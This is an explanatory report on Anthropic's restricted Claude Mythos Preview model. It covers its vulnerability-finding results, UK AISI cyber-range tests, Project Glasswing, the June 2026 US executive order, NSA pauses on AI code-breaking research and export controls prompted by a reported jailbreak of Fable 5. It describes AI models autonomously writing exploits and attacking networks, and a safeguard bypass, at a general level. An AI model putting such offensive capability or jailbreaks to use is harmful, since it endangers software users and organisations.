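Mythos Preview could also exploit flaws that were already public, which matters to anyone slow to install updates. Researchers gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half. One of the harder attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The user did not need to be an expert. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit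 the next morning.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws. People had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by then. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

### The UK institute's test

Anthropic ran all of those tests itself. The best early outside check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from looking around the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

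Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed it before, and the runner-up, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems. In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

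These networks had no staff watching for intruders and no software to block suspicious behaviour. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could use methods that might get a real intruder caught. It also started with access to the network, which an attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was inside, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

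The test network had no defenders, so the 3 completed runs are a poor guide to how often Mythos Preview would succeed against a real company. This matters much less for the comparison with Opus 4.6, which faced the same network. AISI also limited how much text each model could process in an attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so its score may understate what a patient attacker with more money could do.

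### Who got access to the model

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026): the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model.

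Participants were to use the model for defence, which included staging attacks on their own systems and searching their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

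On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Access widened again in August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model's successor was available in the company's code-scanning product. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader programme that has three levels of access and is open to security professionals who qualify.

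In April, though, nearly everyone else had to rely on weaker public models. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for access. Chinese organisations could not expect access because Anthropic had barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from its models in 2025.

A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the restricted model at a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Anthropic refused. telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing the New York Times, reports that White House National Security Council officials were alarmed and that US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The Trump administration was finishing an executive order on AI at the time, according to The European Conservative's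 *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*.

China could still get some of the benefits despite its exclusion. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux or a web browser, Chinese users can install the same update. But Chinese companies could not use the model to look for flaws in the software they write themselves.

### Far more reports than patches

Anthropic and its partners were soon finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported over 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

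Public figures exist only for the open-source part of this work. The May figures for reports and patches below come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The November figures, the latest available, come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
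|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, not only Mythos Preview. A candidate may also turn out not to be a flaw, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the remaining 31,000 or so, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious.

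Human work limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and then the maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a fix that doesn't break anything. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can fix their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product, customers used a public model to patch over 2,100 flaws.

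On 8 October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their project and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the company had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. That is hard to reconcile with the November dashboard, which lists only 3,225 reports as sent directly, without an outside firm's check. By either figure, maintainers were now doing much of the checking.

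A much lower count of patches also circulated in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. The higher number measures repairs better, but even by that count, 88% of the reported flaws have no known patch.

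### What the sceptics said

Many security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. One complaint was that outsiders had to take its findings on trust. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch in April, so the company withheld the details and published hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, which anyone can use later to check that the document has not changed. It proves that Anthropic had written the document by a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious or even real. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy about the data" and called the refusal to release details a big problem.

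The evidence has since improved. By November the findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 advisories on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. The flaws are in well-known software such as Linux, LibreOffice and the encryption library OpenSSL. These records now clearly show that Anthropic's models find real flaws in important programs. The count of serious flaws still relies on firms that Anthropic hired and on what its partners choose to reveal.

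The model's severity ratings proved less reliable. In April, reviewers agreed with nearly all the ratings they checked, but they had checked only 198 reports. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, were as serious as the model had estimated. Cornelißen cites a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The April claim of thousands of serious flaws could still be true, given the number of candidates, but the model's own ratings need independent checking.

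The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, received especially few useful findings. In May, its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview. After hours of checking, only one low-severity flaw remained. In November, according to Cornelißen and Poireault's accounts, he said he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic and had published 34. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided.

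Curl is an unusually hard test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code. The result still suggests that earlier tools could find most of what Mythos Preview found. Stanislav Fort, who works at AISLE, a start-up that sells a competing system, made that argument more generally in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the faulty piece of FreeBSD code, explained its purpose, and asked eight small, cheap models to look for security flaws. All eight found the flaw.

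Fort had given the models the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files. A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the patched code. When Fort tested six models three times each on the patched code, only one was right every time, and three were wrong every time. A model that reports flaws in safe code would flood maintainers with false reports. Fort acknowledged this problem and also wrote that the tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

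AISLE later answered part of the objection. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple program built around small models found the FreeBSD flaw while scanning whole codebases, without being told where to look. The program also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. So finding flaws, at least of the simpler kinds, did not require Mythos Preview. The evidence that small models could write the exploit is weaker. When Fort described the main obstacle to the FreeBSD attack, the models suggested ways around it, but he did not test whether the suggestions worked.

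The research group Epoch AI compared the public evidence in June and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

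Critics also suspected a commercial motive. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was "an overhyped marketing campaign", and noted that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs he could credit to Anthropic. Anthropic did stand to gain, because the announcement brought it attention and the partners would start paying once their credits ran out. But a commercial motive cannot explain the UK institute's results. The low number of attacks is also weak evidence of hype, because private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. VulnCheck and AISLE also sell products, but that is no more reason to dismiss their data than Anthropic's.

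### The argument for holding the model back

Anthropic's main argument for restricting the release was that defenders needed a head start. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers could have used it the same day, while defenders would have needed weeks or months to check flaws, write patches and get people to install them. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

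The company expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, which some people feared would help attackers when they first came into wide use. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they also became a standard tool developers use to secure their software.

The weak point in the argument is that a head start is useful only while others lack the same ability. Anthropic had no control over what other developers would release, and it predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on one of AISI's tests, completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in May, as Mythos Preview had in April. Epoch AI's broader comparison was more favourable to Anthropic, but it still put GPT-5.5 only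 several months behind at writing exploits.

The restriction could still be worthwhile if partners used those months well. Mozilla's 271 repairs will protect Firefox users whatever models rivals release. Open-source projects did much worse, with maintainers patching only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by seven months after the launch. Thousands more confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. A longer head start would have helped these projects only if they also had more people to check and fix the code.

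Restricting the model also had drawbacks for defenders. Fort warned that the emphasis on one restricted model could discourage organisations from using tools they already had, and could give a single company control of an important means of defence. Anthropic agreed that far more people needed access, and estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members even after it expanded that month.

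## The US executive order of June 2026 and how it was carried out

While Anthropic was choosing who could use Claude Mythos Preview, the US government was deciding how much influence it wanted over such models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for security agencies to examine the strongest models before most other organisations get access to them. The administration has not published the scheme's rules. By December the NSA had also persuaded three AI companies to pause research into breaking codes, according to Reuters.

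### The order Trump declined to sign in May

In April, regulators discussed the model with the big banks. Other government agencies wanted to use it despite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to do the same shortly before the order, but CAISI could not delay a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that this testing was enough, and that stronger powers would tempt officials into "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". Some in the administration wanted stronger powers, and a few officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs.

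The draft that reached Trump was much weaker. Developers could choose to show the government a model up to 90 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and the text ruled out compulsory licences. The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May and then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight lobbying campaign by people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

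The delay lasted 12 days. Officials were already working on another seven-page draft by 24 May, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post about a later lawsuit. The order Trump signed was nearly identical to the cancelled one, except that it shortened the 90 days to 30.

### What the order contains

The order consists mostly of tasks with deadlines. The main tasks are listed below, with the due dates that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, calculated in July.

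| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies, and spread defensive AI tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | White House budget office | 2 July |
| Develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

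CISA's directives are compulsory for civilian federal agencies. The order also directed CISA to help state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". This help could matter more to them than anything else in the order, since small organisations rarely have security specialists. But the order provided no new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

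Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the classified test and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. The order gives none of the three a veto. It also doesn't publicly define a covered model, so a developer can find out whether its model qualifies only by asking the government.

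Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask for that determination while its model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it and help officials choose which trusted partners, such as banks or power companies, will get it early.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum length for this review and no limit on the time between the partners' access and public release. A developer that hands over a model on 1 September might give it to banks and utilities by 1 October, and the public might get it a week later or the following spring. News reports often misstate this timing. For example, Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive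 order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes a review of up to 30 days before models "are released".

Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. But 3(c) limits only section 3, not the powers that Congress has granted elsewhere, including the export controls that the administration used against two Anthropic models within two weeks of the signing.

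In a companion memorandum of 5 June, Trump instructed the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". He also told them to help developers protect their data centres and models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

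The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after it was due. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes it as an attempt to centralize finding and fixing flaws. It is meant to stop several organisations from searching the same code, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. Companies take part voluntarily.

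During Project Glasswing, maintainers could not keep up with the reports, which showed why someone might want such a body. Security experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). I think the experts are right about the limits, because someone would still have to write the patches. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 fiscal year.

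The government has released little that would let outsiders judge what Gold Eagle has achieved. In a lawsuit described below, it has also withheld records of the terms on which AI companies take part.

Another problem is that the Treasury has to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. The order leaves open whether the agency may use a flaw it learns of through Gold Eagle before the software's maker has fixed it, and does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which governs such decisions. American officials suspect China's intelligence service of exploiting flaws that companies in China have to report. A company invited to join Gold Eagle might have a similar worry about the NSA, though it can refuse to take part.

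A central store of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service raised the same risk for sensitive data in federal systems generally. By 1 December the risk was harder to dismiss because financial regulators were defending their own security to Congress after a breach of a Treasury system, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026).

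### Voluntary review in practice

The administration was influencing model releases weeks before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that federal officials had vetted. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, OpenAI did not want such vetting to become the "long-term default" but cooperated because it thought this was the best way to win wider access later.

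The order did not require OpenAI to agree, but the company had just seen the government bar foreigners from using a rival's model. The Brennan Center (2026) thought this might preview how the administration would regulate AI. When the order was signed, one commentator predicted that it would produce "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." The same commentator later wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had confirmed the prediction.

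The framework was ready by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The administration still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the rules, since the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

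The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents setting out the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the terms for joining Gold Eagle and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

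One of the withheld records is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". According to Bot Mutiny, the government cited three exemptions from the freedom of information law to withhold it, including the one for classified information. This appears to conflict with Constantin's report in August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The document may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it later.

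Nobody outside the government and the companies involved can therefore say how many covered frontier models there are. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not explained which models the framework covers, or whether a developer in the scheme may share its model with foreign governments. The second question matters to allies that do their own testing, such as Britain.

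The closest thing to news of designations came on 6 December, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or say whether officials had used the order's procedure. If his account is correct, the government has in practice been deciding whether some models can be released, which section 3(c) was supposed to rule out. Developers may have agreed to each delay, but their agreement is weaker evidence of consent when refusing could have led to export controls.

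### The NSA and code-breaking research

The most sensitive dispute has been over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret. Common methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on calculations that are easy to do in one direction and extremely hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse them, so governments have been preparing to replace these methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. An earlier executive order in 2026 had given US federal agencies until 2030, instead of 2035, to finish the switch. In August, the Treasury offered to help financial firms prepare (Geller, 2026, *Treasury to help financial firms transition to quantum-resistant encryption*).

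AI gave them a more immediate reason to hurry. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked the companies to pause the work, partly because they feared China might steal it.

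All three did so, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic had been holding off since October, according to one of the sources, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said there was no "immediate and widespread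 threat". But foreign intelligence services can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, so a slow switch leaves messages sent in the meantime exposed.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement confirming that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish the attacks. Both planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously intended.

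The announcement was easy to confuse with other work that Anthropic published that week. Those papers slightly weakened the mathematical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in their long-term security. The joint statement describes the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to this work and continues to recommend the new standards. That advice is still sensible, because organisations that keep the older methods are exposed to the weaknesses in them. Organisations should also make their systems easy to change again.

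The case for secrecy is stronger for a weakness in the mathematics of RSA than for an ordinary software flaw. A maker can patch a faulty program in days, but a weakness in RSA affects every product that uses it, and replacing them all will take years. If someone published a practical attack in the meantime, most users would have no quick defence.

The NSA wants to go further, according to the Reuters sources, and has shown the companies proposed rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limit customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant discoveries first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or how anyone would enforce them. Clearances for theoretical research would be the toughest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the US government tried and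 failed to restrict encryption software.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's right to decide who sees such work, and called code-breaking a "huge national security issue". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. I find this a persuasive argument against a long pause, because mathematical discoveries do not depend on any one company's model. A short pause while systems are being replaced is easier to defend.

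Giving the NSA a first look would also bring American practice closer to the Chinese reporting rules that the US government criticizes. The proposal covers a much narrower class of discoveries than the Chinese rules do, but it would give them directly to an agency whose work includes breaking foreign codes. The NSA would then have to choose between warning everyone about a discovery and using it to read more of other countries' messages.

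The NSA denied on 8 December that it was "slowing down advances in technology". In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), it said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and staff. In the quoted passages, the NSA does not say whether it had asked for the pauses.

### Arguments over the scheme

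Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that it is fast, since Trump created it without waiting for Congress and officials can change the test whenever models improve. The NSA also has expertise that civilian agencies lack. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to probe the best models and handle an encryption emergency, and calls its work with the companies "smart, proactive thinking".

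Some of the secrecy is also justified. A published test would show foreign hackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on it. Critics accept this. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a rough measure, such as the computing power used in training, so developers can tell whether the rules might apply to them. There is no obvious security reason to hide such a measure or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

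One of the two main complaints in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The status is valuable because it lets a company use a model before its competitors can. Without public criteria, a rejected company cannot tell whether officials treated it fairly. The federation wants NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to publish the criteria.

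It also complains that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order requires other agencies to help develop the test, but the director makes the final decision. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, with the agencies still making the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

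Critics disagree about whether the scheme is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and the Congressional Research Service warned that it could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, the definition of a covered model was too narrow or the review was too short. In October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing compulsory, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order would give officials more ways to control AI, and wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached a similar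 conclusion.

The record since June supports the second group more than the first. The government has shaped at least one major release and reportedly stopped others, without having to publish a rule or defend a decision in court. Compulsory licensing under a statute could be less arbitrary, because Congress would have to define which models it covers and developers could appeal.

Others object to any review that slows American companies in their competition with China. Trump gave this reason for cancelling the May signing, and RANE warned that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. The 30-day review alone seems unlikely to do much damage, because Anthropic expected many other companies to take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview, and a developer can keep improving its model while the government tests it. The open-ended wait between release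 to trusted partners and release to the public could do much more. So could uncertainty for foreign customers, who cannot know when Washington will let them use the next American model, while the order does not prevent them from downloading a Chinese one.

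## The US export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

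### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing members for defensive work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms also helped test the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.

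Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the government's action. Administration officials said that Anthropic did not take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. These accounts could all be true, since officials may have asked the company to withdraw the model without showing it their evidence.

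The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

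Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in statute. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

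### The exemption, OpenAI's preview and the withdrawal

Lutnick loosened the controls on 26 June. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported.

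At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, which began the same day with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the request followed concerns from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, and that the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before hostile governments or criminals could use the model.

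Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the threat behind such requests fairly explicit. He told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Trump's order, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

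Lutnick's withdrawal letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic published a fuller list of its own:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
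- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publishing them, and take part in what became the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this was already happening through CAISI's tests, but the threat of renewed controls was new. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. They had represented a company that sued over the controls, but the quoted text of the letter supports their reading.

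### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the letter on this point. The fear was reasonable in general. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used an earlier Claude model for espionage.

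Anthropic replied that the reported jailbreak had not exposed those abilities. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Kimi K2.7 could do this, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence would not have stopped it from doing anything described in Amazon's report.

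This finding warrants caution because Anthropic ran the tests itself, had much to gain from the result, and did not say whether it had pointed the weaker models to the faulty code, as Fort had in his tests of small models. Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws, and on 30 June it added the exploit demonstration.

Still, the outside evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has published nothing to contradict the tests. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested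 both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to come down within 90 minutes.

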